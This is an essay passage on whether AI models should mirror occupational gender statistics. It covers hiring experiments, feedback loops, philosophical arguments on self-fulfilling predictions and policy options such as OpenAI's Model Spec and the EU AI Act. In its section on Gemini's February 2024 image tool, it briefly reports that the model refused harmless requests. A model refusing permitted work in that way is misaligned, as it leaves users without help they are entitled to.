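| Withholding a tool from random users of a hiring platform | The tool's effect on applications and hiring | Slow effects, and effects on people outside the experiment |
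| Staggered adoption across firms | How a firm's hiring changes after it adopts a tool | Other tools and events that arrive at the same time |
| Following advised students | Whether advice changes courses and first jobs | Whether those changes reach later models |
| Simulation | What would happen if people followed the advice | Whether people follow it |

Platforms can run very large experiments. Wiles and Horton's experiment on AI-written job posts included 181,962 new employers, but the researchers followed each post for only 14 days. To measure uptake, they also generated drafts for the comparison group without showing them to employers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the posts were 0.65 similar to the AI drafts when employers were offered one and 0.30 when they weren't, though the researchers generated the two sets of drafts from slightly different information.

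*Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (Van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton, 2023) reports an even larger experiment, in which a random half of 480,948 new jobseekers received an older kind of writing tool that corrected errors and suggested clearer wording. The tool raised the chance of being hired by 8% (95% interval 3% to 13%). The data ended a month after the last person joined, and the experiment still had fewer people than the one-year study in the earlier table would need.

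The researchers also acknowledge that they can't tell whether the jobseekers who had the tool took jobs from others. If a tool helped some women get engineering jobs that other women would otherwise have got, an experiment would show a benefit even though women's share of engineers stayed the same.

When firms adopt a tool at different times, researchers can compare early adopters with firms that haven't adopted it yet, and follow both for years. But early adopters may differ from the rest, and both groups may use other AI tools. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) describes a similar problem in a study of the cover-letter tool that Freelancer.com introduced in April 2023. OpenAI had released GPT-4 a month earlier, and some workers without the site's tool may have begun using it, which could lead the study to underestimate the effect of AI.

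Following students is the most direct way to find out whether career advice changes who enters an occupation. Comparing students who ask chatbots with those who don't would be misleading, because the two groups may have had different plans from the start. Randomly varying whether the chatbot knows a student's gender, as described earlier, would avoid this problem. Within a few years, researchers could see which courses the students chose, but they would have to wait longer to see which jobs the students took.

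### Why multiplying the links can mislead

Researchers who can't observe a whole loop might estimate each link separately and multiply the results. For example, one experiment might find that a chatbot lowers girls' confidence in engineering by 5 points on average, and another that each point of confidence raises the share of girls who apply by 0.4 percentage points. Multiplying the two suggests that the share who apply will fall by 2 percentage points.

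But the chatbot might lower confidence only in girls who choose courses by their marks, and their applications would then stay the same. The table shows this case and two others. In every row, confidence has no effect on applications for the half of the girls who choose by their marks. For the other half, each point of confidence changes applications by 0.8 points, so the average effect is 0.4 points.

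| Change in confidence, girls who choose by confidence | Change in confidence, girls who choose by marks | Average change in confidence | Predicted change in applications | Actual change in applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | −5 | −2 | 0 |
| −10 | +10 | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| −10 | +14 | +2 | +0.8 | −4 |

Multiplication misses a real effect in the second row and gets the direction wrong in the third. Glynn (2012) explains in *The Product and Difference Fallacies for Indirect Effects* that both mistakes can happen even when the estimate of each link is unbiased. Larger samples would not help, because the two links operate in different people. Imai and colleagues point out that randomising both the first cause and the intermediate step isn't enough to identify the mechanism that connects them.

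Medical statisticians face the same problem when they use a quick measure, such as blood pressure, in place of a slow outcome, such as survival. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) describes how a treatment can make the outcome worse even when the treatment improves the quick measure and a better quick measure improves the outcome. The third row is an example.

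*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives conditions that rule this out. For the chatbot, they would require that:

- more confident girls are at least as likely to apply;
- the chatbot doesn't reduce the share of girls above any given level of confidence;
- among equally confident girls, those who used the chatbot are at least as likely to apply.

The second condition fails in the third row because the chatbot makes some girls less confident, even though average confidence rises. Researchers can't check all these conditions if one study measured only confidence and another only applications.

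These loops are even harder to measure when the evidence for each link comes from different countries and models, as most of the evidence on AI and occupations does. Multiplying the estimated effects of the links can still show whether a proposed loop would need implausibly large effects, but it can't show that the loop exists.

### Simulating a financial life

Researchers can avoid the wait by simulating what would happen if people followed a model's advice. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) does this for money instead of careers. The researchers, from MIT and Stanford, asked US adults to write requests for advice on spending and investing, and kept the requests from 952 of them.

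They then simulated 1,000 people from age 22 to at most 90. Each year, the program gave each simulated person a request from a real person of similar age, income and employment status, and updated any figures in it. GPT-5.2 answered the request, and a smaller model turned its answer into amounts to spend, save and invest. The program then added random events, such as job losses and market movements, and carried the new balances into the next year.

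The simulated people had about $60,000 (4.1%) less wealth at age 60 when women wrote the requests than when men did. Both simulations used the same random events, so the gap came from the requests and the advice. It arose mainly because GPT-5.2 advised putting less money into shares in response to women's requests.

This could have happened because women and men asked different questions, or because the model treated them differently. To separate these explanations, the researchers took the 83% of requests that did not reveal the writer's gender and added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at random, so the stated gender did not always match the writer's.

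They could then compare women's and men's wording under the same label, and the two labels on similar requests. Women's wording lowered the recommended share of wealth in diversified stock funds by 0.96 percentage points, and the female label lowered it by 0.54. About two thirds of the 1.5-point gap came from wording and one third from the label. This split applies to one year's advice, not to the $60,000 gap in wealth. Comparing labels also measures only the response to an explicit statement of gender, not to subtler signs of it.

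A user would be very unlikely to notice such a gap. When the researchers sent the same request five times, the recommended share of wealth in stocks had a median standard deviation of 6.5 points, more than four times the combined gap. The two measures of stock holdings differ slightly, however.

Researchers could use the same method for career advice by collecting students' own questions, adding gender labels at random, and measuring how much of any difference in the advice comes from the students' wording. If girls described their abilities more modestly than boys did, hiding their gender from the chatbot would not remove the part of the gap caused by wording.

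The later steps would be harder to simulate. If someone saves $500, the effect on next year's balance can be calculated from the investment return. No comparable rule predicts how many girls will choose nursing after a chatbot suggests it. Choukhmane and colleagues stress that their results describe the effect of following advice, not of receiving it. They also don't train a new model on the simulated lives, so their simulation doesn't test a complete loop.

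### What a null result would show

A study that finds no effect is informative only if it could have detected one. Suppose researchers compared 5,000 workers per group after ten years and found no difference in women's share. The margin of error would be about 1.7 percentage points, so the result would be consistent with both no effect and the worked model's 1.3-point effect. With 18,000 workers per group, the margin would be about 0.9 points, and the same result would be good evidence against a 1.3-point effect.

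Even a precise null result would apply only to the models, occupations and years studied. It could also hide real effects if one model drew women into an occupation while another drew them away, or if the comparison group had been using AI too.

A null result for an early link can be more useful, because a loop needs all its links. If a large experiment found that telling a chatbot a student's gender had no overall effect on course choices, researchers would have little reason to look for effects of that information on the workforce. They would still have to check whether some girls had moved towards engineering while others had moved away. The result also wouldn't apply to job advertisements, or to AI-written text that returns to training data without changing anyone's career.

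## Whether self-fulfilling effects defeat the accuracy defence

According to the accuracy defence, a model should mirror labour statistics because they show the world as it is. This is easiest to accept if the model's outputs don't affect the statistics, just as a weather forecast doesn't affect the weather. But if a chatbot's outputs changed who became an engineer, they might match the statistics partly because they had helped to produce them.

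### The argument against the defence

Someone who wants to use feedback loops against the accuracy defence can argue as follows:

1. A model's outputs influence who enters an occupation.
2. Women's share of the occupation therefore depends partly on those outputs.
3. Two models that portray different shares of women could therefore both turn out accurate, each in the workforce that it helped to produce.
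4. Accuracy therefore can't tell a developer which of the two models to build, so it can't justify mirroring by itself.

There is little evidence that AI outputs influence who enters an occupation. Experiments have found that these outputs can shift what people write and how they judge others, mostly within a single session, but none has measured whether this changes the makeup of a workforce. The argument therefore depends on an unmeasured effect.

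Even if AI outputs influence who becomes an engineer, there could still be only one share of women among engineers that a model could match in the long run.

### Two towns with the same talent

Suppose young people in two towns, Ashby and Burley, have the same talents and interests. Women are 20% of the engineers in Ashby and 50% in Burley. Ashby's main employer refused to train women as engineers until a generation ago. Each town now starts using a chatbot whose outputs have the same proportion of women among engineers as the town's own workforce. As in the earlier worked model, 5% of jobs turn over each year, and the outputs have a weight of 0.2 in deciding who enters.

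What happens next depends on what young women would do without the chatbot. Suppose, as in the earlier threshold example, that they hesitate to enter an occupation with very few women. Young women would then make up 20% of entrants while women hold less than 22% of the jobs, and 50% once women hold more than that.

With mirroring, women remain 20% of entrants in Ashby and 50% in Burley. Both models match local statistics perfectly every year, even though the young people in the two towns don't differ.

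Now suppose that half of the engineers in the Ashby chatbot's outputs had been women from the start. At first, the outputs would have overstated women's share of the jobs by 30 points. But that share would have passed 22% in the eighth year, as in the earlier example, and from then on half of all entrants would have been women, so the outputs would slowly have become accurate. In Ashby, then, a model could portray either 20% or 50% of engineers as women and end up matching the workforce.

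The result is different without a threshold, when women would be half of all entrants in both towns no matter how few already worked there. The table compares the two cases.

| Women's share of Ashby's engineers | After 10 years | After 30 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold, mirroring | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| Threshold, half of outputs women | 24.7% | 40.9% | 46.8% |
| No threshold, mirroring | 30.1% | 41.2% | 46.1% |
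| No threshold, half of outputs women | 32.0% | 43.6% | 47.7% |

Without the threshold, Ashby eventually catches up with Burley under either of these chatbots, and mirroring only delays this. The argument fails because two different models could not both turn out accurate. If a model always made x% of its engineers women, women's long-run share of engineering jobs would be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × x%, which equals x% only when x is 50. If x were 20, women would end up as 44% of the town's engineers, and anyone who checked would see the model's error.

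Accuracy alone still doesn't justify mirroring. After ten years of mirroring, women hold 30.1% of the engineering jobs instead of 32.0%. A model that now depicts 30.1% of engineers as women is accurate, but its earlier outputs caused part of the shortfall. Some women also became engineers later than they would have, or not at all, and a test of accuracy doesn't measure that effect. Defenders of mirroring would also have to argue that the delay is acceptable.

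Even with the threshold, the argument doesn't defeat the claim that mirroring is accurate. Its defenders can point out that mirroring was accurate in Ashby every year, while the alternative was still about three points off after 50 years. If the only aim is to match this year's statistics, mirroring is always the better policy. But by that standard it would also be the better policy in Burley, or in a town where women were 2% of engineers. Matching the statistics gives no reason to think that Ashby's workforce is the one its young people would choose in better conditions, or that the outputs haven't affected it. So if the threshold exists and the influence is large enough, the argument does defeat the claim that mirroring is neutral.

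### Predictions that hide mistakes

In Ashby, women's share of engineers would have stayed at 20% even without a chatbot, so it may seem wrong to hold mirroring responsible for it. King and Mertens (2023) offer terms for such cases in *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction*. They call a self-fulfilling prediction "transformative" if the outcome would not have happened without it, and "operative" if it helped bring about something that would have happened anyway. They compare an operative prediction to a careless bonfire that starts a forest fire shortly before lightning would have started one.

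King and Mertens, unlike Merton, don't require the prediction to be false at first, so their definition also covers self-sustaining beliefs. It does require someone to treat the prediction as credible and bring about the outcome by acting on it. A chatbot's ranking of careers for Maria could meet those conditions. A story about a male engineer isn't a prediction, although a reader who sees many such stories may come to expect engineers to be men.

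Their main criticism is that self-fulfilling predictions conceal mistakes. They imagine police captains who receive daily forecasts of where crime will be high, which a software bug has made random. One captain sends extra officers to the forecast areas, where they record more crime, so the forecasts seem to work. Another changes which officers patrol those areas without adding any, and finds after a month that the forecasts were wrong. A third sends officers away from the areas to spare them stress, and also notices a problem, because the remaining officers record little crime where the software forecast a lot.

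A developer who checks a model against labour statistics could be in the same position as the captain who adds patrols. Suppose the developer of Ashby's chatbot wrongly believes that young women there have little interest in engineering. With the threshold, the statistics will never contradict this belief. King and Mertens call it a "process mistake" to treat something as independent of one's own activity when it isn't. The developer would repeat this mistake by trusting the chatbot more after each successful check.

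The error is less well hidden without the threshold. Women's share of Ashby's engineers would then keep rising, and a developer who looked at the trend as well as the latest figure would realise that the skew was not fixed. Comparing users with people who had not used the chatbot could also expose the error, but such people are hard to find once a tool is widely used.

Judgements about individuals can hide mistakes in the same way. In *Making a Murderer*, Khosrowi and van Basshuysen describe a risk-assessment tool that labels a defendant likely to reoffend. A court imprisons him, and prison becomes the main cause of his later crimes, so the tool classified him correctly but for the wrong reasons. Similarly, if screening software rejects Maria for an engineering post and she spends three years in an office job, the next employer will see little engineering experience, which seems to confirm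 the low score.

*We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions* (2025) argues that AI fairness researchers have paid little attention to the ethics of predictions that affect the outcomes they predict. Feminist philosophers were already discussing a closely related problem in the early 1990s.

### Mistaking an enforced pattern for a natural one

Sally Haslanger examined in a 1993 essay how reasoning that seems objective can keep an unequal arrangement in place, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Objectification* explains. People notice a regularity, attribute it to the nature of the thing, and plan around it. For example, if ferns die without water, we conclude that ferns need water, and we water them.

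This reasoning works for ferns because we didn't make them need water. But suppose that women in some society defer to men because men have power over them. Someone who reasons in the same way will falsely conclude that women are deferential by nature. People will then arrange work and family life to suit this supposed nature, and trying to change it will look pointless. Haslanger argued that the reasoning is bad because it produces false beliefs and helps to preserve the inequality that seemed to support them.

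The accuracy defence doesn't have to include this mistake. A model can report that 20% of Ashby's engineers are women without implying anything about why. Haslanger's criticism applies to people who infer from that figure that engineering doesn't suit women, and to a chatbot whose advice depends on that inference.

Notes for a course at Middlebury College question whether rational people ever reason as Haslanger described, since most of them know that a correlation can be misleading. A comment on the notes proposes a milder version, in which people use a regularity as a guide to future behaviour without making any claim about natures. This is closer to how a language model works, because it learns regularities in text without needing an explanation for them. The milder version can still mislead in Ashby, where past behaviour is a good guide to the future only while nothing disturbs the pattern.

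Rae Langton added that the same reasoning can produce beliefs that are true but unjustified. Objective people adjust their beliefs to fit the world, but people with power may make the world fit their beliefs and then take the match as a sign of their objectivity. In Langton's view, a man who forces women to be submissive and then observes that they are believes something true "for the wrong reasons".

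Papadaki disputes this in *Women's Objectification and the Norm of Assumed Objectivity* (2008), arguing that the reasoning leads to false beliefs but not to true, unjustified ones. Papadaki's view seems better for labour statistics. If a count of Ashby's engineers finds that 20% are women, it is good evidence for that figure, even if a chatbot's earlier outputs affected who those engineers were. It would be poor evidence only for a claim about what women are suited to.

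Langton's point applies better to mirroring when it describes the whole loop. Developers adjust the model to fit the statistics, and its outputs may then help keep those statistics unchanged. An observer who sees only the adjustment will think that the world influences the model but not the reverse.

The philosopher Ian Hacking described a more general pattern, which he called a looping effect. People who learn how others classify them may change their behaviour, and the classification may then have to change to match. This doesn't require anyone to hold power over them, and their new behaviour need not confirm the original description. A girl who hears that most engineers are men might avoid the field or become determined to enter it. Hacking's idea therefore supports the claim that descriptions and people can affect each other, but not that mirroring preserves a skew.

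Haslanger (2007), in *But Mom, Crop-Tops Are Cute!*, presents the problem as a puzzle about a school where everyone thinks that girls who wear track suits are dorks. Because everyone thinks so, a girl who wears one really does count as a dork. A pupil should apparently believe this because it is true, but she should apparently also not believe it, because the shared belief makes it true and it would be better if it were false.

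One solution is to say that the pupil should believe it for the sake of accuracy but, for moral reasons, should not. Haslanger sees something right in this but finds it insufficient, partly because people can't simply choose what to believe. The distinction works better for model outputs, because developers have some choice over what a model writes. They can accept that a figure is correct and still ask whether a story or a piece of advice should reproduce it.

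Haslanger also thinks that "dork" is a misguided category, unlike "member of the track team". The share of engineers who are women is more like membership of the track team, because it is based on a count. Someone who wishes the number were different has no reason to reject it as an illusion.

### Hellman on compounding injustice

All of these arguments depend on beliefs or predictions influencing the world they describe. The legal scholar Deborah Hellman makes a different argument, which would apply to a model even if its outputs never changed any statistics.

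Hellman argues that we have a duty not to compound injustice. If someone has been wronged, we have a reason not to treat them worse because of the effects of that wrong. One of Hellman's examples is an insurer that charges a woman more for life insurance because her partner beats her. The insurer didn't cause the violence, and its estimate of the risk may be correct, but charging her more because of the violence adds to the harm she has already suffered.

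In Ashby, women are rare among engineers partly because an employer once refused to train them. If a chatbot ranks engineering lower for Maria because so few local engineers are women, it extends the effects of that refusal to someone born after it. She would have grounds for complaint even if no other girl received the same advice and no later model learned from it.

This argument applies only as far as the skew comes from injustice, and the causes of occupational skews are in dispute. If women avoided engineering purely because they preferred other work, there would be no injustice to compound. The duty not to compound injustice can also conflict with other duties. A firm that needs someone to certify a bridge can't give the job to an applicant without the training, even if she lacks it because of discrimination.

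The duty matters most when a model judges a particular person, because a real person can then be harmed. It matters less when a model writes a story, since an invented engineer can't be harmed, though a reader might be. The duty gives no reason to withhold a statistic.

### Effects that may be too small to matter

Defenders of mirroring can reply that a chatbot's influence on careers is probably tiny. This objection is stronger than it may seem, because a small influence shrinks the effect and can also remove the step the argument depends on.

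In the version of Ashby with the threshold, a chatbot that makes half of its engineers women raises women's share of entrants by 30w percentage points from 20%, where w is the weight of the outputs. Women's share of the jobs can pass the 22% threshold only if w is above about 0.067. The earlier estimate of w for career advice was 0.09 if the advice counts for half of the decision among those who ask a chatbot, and women's share of the jobs would then pass 22% in the 27th year. If the advice counts for only a tenth, w is 0.018, women are 20.5% of entrants, and Ashby never crosses the threshold.

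The self-fulfilment argument would fail in that last case, because a model that always portrayed 50% women would never become accurate, and only a figure of 20% would match Ashby's workforce in the long run.

The objection is strong for statistics and stories, because a single figure or story has little effect on anybody and only their combined effect could matter. It is weaker for judgements, since a model that rejects an applicant because of her gender denies her a job even if women's share of engineers doesn't measurably change.

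### People who choose for themselves

Another reply is that nobody forces young people to follow a chatbot's advice. If women in Ashby hear that few engineers are women and decide to do something else, the decision is theirs.

That may be so, but the argument requires only that their choices be influenced, and influenced choices can still be free. In the threshold example, each young woman may have a sensible reason to avoid a workplace with very few women. Together, their choices ensure that the next young woman faces the same workplace. They might all prefer a town where half the engineers were women, but none can bring it about alone.

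Respect for people's choices is a reason to tell them the statistics, since they can't plan around facts they don't have. It is also a reason not to rewrite every story to push readers towards a particular career. But readers can discount a skewed set of stories only if they know it is skewed, and most see one story at a time.

The reply is weakest when a model is used to judge people. An applicant doesn't choose whether screening software rejects her. Maria can choose among the careers a chatbot suggests, but if it left one out because she is a girl, she can't consider it.

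### Users who ask for a statistic

Someone might worry that the self-fulfilment argument would allow a model to give false figures for a good cause. If a girl in Ashby asks what share of local engineers are women, the answer "20%" could discourage her, and enough such answers could help keep the share at 20%.

She should still hear the correct figure. On this argument, accuracy alone can't justify mirroring, but she also asked a factual question and is relying on the answer. A false figure would also leave her less prepared for the workplace she is about to enter.

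The wording of the answer matters, though. Haslanger's *Ideology, Generics, and Common Ground* (2010) discusses generalisations that give no quantity, such as "women are submissive". These tend to suggest that the trait comes from something about women themselves rather than from their circumstances. Whether they sound true also depends only loosely on numbers. Haslanger quotes the philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie's examples: "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus" sounds true although fewer than 1% of them do, while "books are paperbacks" sounds false although more than 80% of them are. A chatbot that tells the girl "engineers are men" could therefore mislead her in a way that "20% of Ashby's engineers are women" does not.

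This justification doesn't apply to a story about an engineer or to career advice for Maria, because neither request is for a fact about the workforce.

### Encyclopedias and statistical offices

If influencing people's choices were enough to discredit accurate information, it would seem to discredit the Bureau of Labor Statistics' tables too. They may also discourage some women from engineering, but no one thinks the Bureau should stop publishing them or adjust the figures.

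But the argument is only that accuracy isn't the whole justification for information that has an influence, and a statistical office has other justifications. Employers and students use its figures to plan, and researchers use them to look for discrimination. Without the figures, nobody could tell whether Ashby and Burley differed.

Statistical tables also only state facts, whereas an encyclopedia may portray people as well. If its editors have room for five photographs of engineers, they must decide how many should show women, and knowing that the workforce is 11% women doesn't settle that number. The argument applies to that decision, but this hardly counts against the argument, since picture editors already consider more than statistics.

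Neither institution normally judges individuals. If an encyclopedia included a questionnaire that asked readers their gender and ranked engineering lower for girls, it would deserve the same criticism as a chatbot that did so.

### Corrective outputs also influence people

The hardest objection for critics of mirroring is that every alternative also influences the workforce. In Ashby, a chatbot that portrays half of its engineers as women would help to create the workforce that later makes its outputs accurate. If this kind of influence means that mirroring isn't neutral, then portraying an even split isn't neutral either.

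Without a threshold, the objection goes further and gives a reason to prefer mirroring. Suppose that, in a third town, women would be 30% of entrants if no model influenced them, for reasons that nobody finds unfair. Under mirroring, women's share of the jobs still ends up at 30%, however slowly. A chatbot that always made half of its engineers women would raise the long-run share to

0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 50% = 34%.

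Anyone who thinks that people's own preferences should decide the matter could reasonably accept the delay to avoid a permanent push. This may be the best case for mirroring, but it rests on mirroring's consequences, not its accuracy. It also assumes that the 30% reflects preferences rather than obstacles, and that no threshold keeps the occupation stuck below it.

For factual questions, the objection hardly matters, because a "corrected" statistic would be false whatever its effects. It matters most for stories and other portrayals, where a model can't avoid producing some mix of women and men, and any mix might influence readers. Career advice to a particular person, such as Maria, would influence her as well, but a chatbot could rank careers by her marks and interests without using any figure for women's share of engineers, real or corrected.

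## Alternatives to mirroring

Objecting to mirroring only helps if some other policy would do better, because a model that writes about engineers has to portray them somehow.

Suppose a teacher asks a chatbot for a reading text for 13-year-olds about ten mechanical engineers who design a new tram. Women made up 11.2% of US mechanical engineers in 2025, so a model that mirrors the workforce would include one woman. If it picked each engineer's gender at random in that proportion, about 30% of the texts would include no women (0.888¹⁰ ≈ 0.30). The table shows what the teacher would get under six other policies.

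| Policy | What the teacher receives | Who decides the mix |
|---|---|---|
| Identical treatment whatever the name | Any mix, with women and men described alike | Nobody, since the policy doesn't cover it |
| Equal portrayal | Five women and five men | The developer |
| A chosen target share, here 30% | Three women and seven men | Whoever sets the target |
| Gender unstated | Ten engineers with surnames and no "he" or "she" | Each pupil, in imagination |
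| Asking the user | A draft, with an offer to change the mix | The teacher |
| Statistics only when asked | No percentages in the text, but the correct figure if a pupil asks | Nobody, so the model needs another policy too |

### Identical treatment whatever the name

This policy suits tasks in which a model judges a particular person, such as screening applicants or advising Maria. OpenAI (2025) adopts it in the Model Spec, a public document on how the company wants its models to behave. In its example, a proof of Pythagoras' theorem that earns Mike 5 out of 5 must earn the same score for a different Maria. The rule has the highest authority in the document, so neither users nor businesses that build on the model can switch it off. It allows exceptions where the law or the context requires them, so a chatbot could presumably still tell a girl about a scholarship for women.

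A model that followed this rule could not steer Maria away from engineering because of her name, so that kind of steering could not feed a loop. The rule would also forbid the slight preference for women that most later chatbots showed in screening audits. But a model could still respond to differences in phrasing or work history that correlate with gender. It would also lose whatever accuracy the base rate would have added, which is little when the model has someone's marks or a full résumé.

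In the school text, the rule affects only the descriptions. The model should be equally likely to put Hannah or David in charge of the brakes, but the rule doesn't determine how many of the engineers should be women.

### Equal portrayal and chosen targets

Equal portrayal suits invented people, because it doesn't misrepresent anyone real. Applied to every occupation, it would reduce both skews towards men and skews towards women, so that ten engineers would include five women and ten nurses would include five men. The shift towards women in recent chatbots' stories doesn't reduce both kinds of skew. Equal portrayal still depends on a judgement that half is the right share, and it usually leaves out non-binary people.

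If half of the ten engineers shown are women, pupils may take them as a sample and conclude that half of all engineers are women. The teacher could prevent this by giving the real figure in one sentence.

A chosen target can be any other share. A school authority might pick women's share of current engineering students, so that the text shows the workplace pupils could join. Whoever chooses the target needs a reason for the number, and people who disagree with the reason will call the target arbitrary.

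Any fixed target for the share of women in AI outputs, like equal portrayal in the earlier worked model, acts as an outside influence rather than part of a loop. In that model, women would hold 40% of the jobs in the long run without AI influence. A target of 50% raises this to 42%, while a target of 30% lowers it to 38%, even though women hold only 20% of the jobs at the start. Only a target of 40% leaves the long-run share unchanged, and nobody can directly observe what that share would be without AI. Enrolment figures from before chatbots are a possible substitute, but they already reflect older influences, such as television and school textbooks.

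A cautious target can also fail completely. In the threshold example, women remain 20% of entrants until they hold 22% of the jobs. A target of 30% raises women's share of entrants to exactly 22%, so their share of the jobs approaches the threshold but never passes it. With a target of 35%, their share of the jobs passes the threshold in the 22nd year, compared with the eighth year under equal portrayal.

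### Leaving gender unstated

When gender doesn't matter to the request, a model can often leave it out. OpenAI gives the example of someone who wants to know what to ask their nurse before a procedure. The model should write "your nurse", not "her". This doesn't make the answer less accurate, because the user never said whether the nurse was a woman.

A text about ten people is harder to write without indicating gender. The model would have to avoid first names as well as pronouns, and 13-year-olds may find ten surnames dull. In Spanish or German, most nouns for "engineer" are masculine or feminine.

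When a text doesn't state an engineer's gender, pupils would also assume one, probably male. In the French-language research described earlier, neutral wording reduced male bias less than naming both the masculine and feminine forms did. The policy may therefore leave pupils' beliefs about engineers unchanged. It does more to weaken the feedback loop through training text, because a page that never calls an engineer "he" doesn't give later models another example of that pairing.

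### Asking the teacher and answering the pupils

Asking gives the user the most control. The Model Spec tells models to weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question. If a user requests a Valentine's card for their husband, the model should ask for details first, because a generic card is of little use. But if someone asks about colleges in Rochester, the model should answer for Rochester, New York, and offer to correct the guess. The school text is more like the Rochester question, so the model could write it with five women and five men, mention this in a line at the end, and offer to change it.

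Different teachers would then make different choices, and no single company would decide how millions of pupils see engineers. But many teachers would probably keep the first draft. OpenAI calls a model's defaults "powerful", which is why it asked more than 1,000 people worldwide for their views and then revised the Model Spec. Users' choices can also preserve a skew, as in the experiments where people preferred gender-biased career recommendations to corrected ones. A model also has no one to ask when a publisher's software generates hundreds of texts overnight.

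Giving statistics only when asked suits factual questions. If a pupil asks whether most mechanical engineers are men, the model should give the correct figure, with the country and year. OpenAI takes the same approach to group differences in general. In its example, a user requests US SAT scores by ethnicity and parental education. OpenAI says the model should report the averages and add that many factors influence them, and that refusing would break its rules.

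A rule of mentioning occupational skews only when asked needs some flexibility. Under the Model Spec, deliberately withholding information that would materially change a user's understanding is a kind of lying. If Maria asks what working as an engineer would be like, it is relevant that most of her colleagues would be men, even though she didn't ask for a percentage.

### What OpenAI's rules leave open

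The Model Spec's fairness section covers decisions about people and factual questions about groups, but it doesn't specify what share of fictional engineers should be women. Another rule in the Spec forbids a model from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda, including by selective emphasis. Someone could cite this rule against a text with five women, but including one woman is also a choice of emphasis. The rule is mainly about viewpoints, so it doesn't settle how many of the engineers should be women.

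OpenAI's safety page also lists the more general aim of evaluating content so that it doesn't reinforce "biases or stereotypes", as ConductAtlas' *Bias evaluation to avoid stereotypes in content* recorded in September 2026. That aim could count against a text with nine men, but it includes no number either.

These details come from the October 2025 version of the Model Spec. OpenAI updated the document on August 18, 2026, and the summary in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mentions some small, unspecified edits but no change to the fairness section. The Model Spec states goals, and the 2025 version says that OpenAI's models did not yet fully meet them.

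### Gemini's images of people in February 2024

Google's best-known attempt at a corrective policy failed publicly. In February 2024, Google added image generation to its Gemini chatbot, then stopped the tool from generating people about three weeks later. According to MobileSyrup, Gemini had produced racially diverse people when users asked for Nazi-era German soldiers, and non-white people when asked for figures such as the US Founding Fathers. Morris (2024) reported in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* that critics, including Elon Musk, called the company "woke".

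Raghavan (2024), the Google executive in charge, wrote in the blog post *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that Google had tuned the tool to show a range of people, because its users live all over the world and someone who asks for football players may not want them all to have the same ethnicity. The tuning did not account for requests that clearly should not produce a range. Separately, the model had become too cautious and refused harmless requests.

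Raghavan's post also says that a request that doesn't specify what the people should be like may produce a range of people, while a request for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular historical setting, should produce what the user asked for. Under this policy, Gemini could include five women in the teacher's tram text, but not if the teacher had asked about the staff of a real workshop in 1890 that employed only men.

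The episode concerned race in images, and the product is long out of date. It is evidence against applying one target to every request, but not against varied portrayals of invented people. The overshoot also left users unable to generate any images of people for a time.

### Whether developers can hit a target

Telling a model what mix to produce works poorly. When Kazemi and colleagues asked for balanced characters, the results overshot balance. Developers may also have overshot in post-training, if they were aiming for equal numbers of women and men in chatbots' biographies.

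Training can hit a narrow target very precisely. *Compositional Bias Control in Large Language Models* (Mahesh, 2025) compares ways of making a model complete sentences such as "The engineer was" with at least one of ten agentic words and one of ten communal words. The target covers wording, not the share of women. The table shows four of the methods.

| Method | Sentences with both kinds of word | Side effect |
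|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 750 example sentences | 99.9% | None clear; used all 100 possible word pairs |
| Training on 750 pairs of better and worse sentences | 4.5% | Two thirds of sentences had neither kind of word |
| Removing gender information from the model's internal representations | 0.1% | 95% of sentences had neither kind of word |
| Forcing the words in during generation | 100% | Repetitive; used only 13 word pairs |

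The third method removed nearly all of the descriptive words instead of balancing them. The fourth met the target by repeating phrases such as "confident and caring".

Mahesh concludes that preference training can't teach a model to include both kinds of word, because a preference only ranks one sentence above another. That conclusion is too strong for one setup, in which preference training also used a quarter of the learning rate used for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning succeeded, but Mahesh generated the example sentences from 18 templates and the test was another short sentence, so the result doesn't show that a model could write a balanced two-page text.

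To control the share of women more simply, developers could have ordinary software pick each character's gender at random and add it to the prompt. Over many stories, the share would match the target. But the software would first have to recognise requests where the gender mix is already fixed, which Gemini failed to do. Equal numbers also don't guarantee equal treatment. When the prompt stated the gender, the final version of OLMo 3 wrote less varied stories about women than about men.

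### The feedback-loop clause in the EU AI Act

Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act describes feedback loops as "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations" (European Commission, *Article 15*). It requires developers to eliminate or reduce this risk as far as possible and to address any loops with suitable measures.

The clause applies only to high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. The Act classes software for recruiting and selecting workers as high-risk, so the clause would cover a screening tool that updates itself every month from an employer's latest hires. On a plain reading, it would not cover a tool that stays fixed until its developer replaces it with a newly trained version, even if the new version's training data included the old one's decisions. It also would not normally cover a general chatbot that writes a school text, because that use isn't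 high-risk, so the loop through published text falls largely outside the clause.

The clause also sets no measurable limit. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in Article 15's robustness rules, which include this clause.

Hiring systems don't have to comply with the EU's duties for high-risk AI yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment moved the start of these duties to December 2, 2027, for hiring software and to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as machinery.

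### What New York City's bias audits measure

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that screen candidates with automated tools to have an independent auditor test each tool every year and to publish a summary of the results. The auditor reports an impact ratio for each group, which is the group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. Auditors calculate these ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations such as Black women. The law does not set a minimum ratio.

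These audits could reveal that a tool treats groups differently, but a feedback loop can strengthen while every impact ratio stays at 1. Suppose 200 women and 800 men apply for engineering jobs, and a tool selects 30% of each group. Some years later, after career advice has steered girls elsewhere, 100 women and 900 men apply, and the tool still selects 30% of each group. Women's share of those selected has fallen from 20% to 10%, but the impact ratio is still 1.

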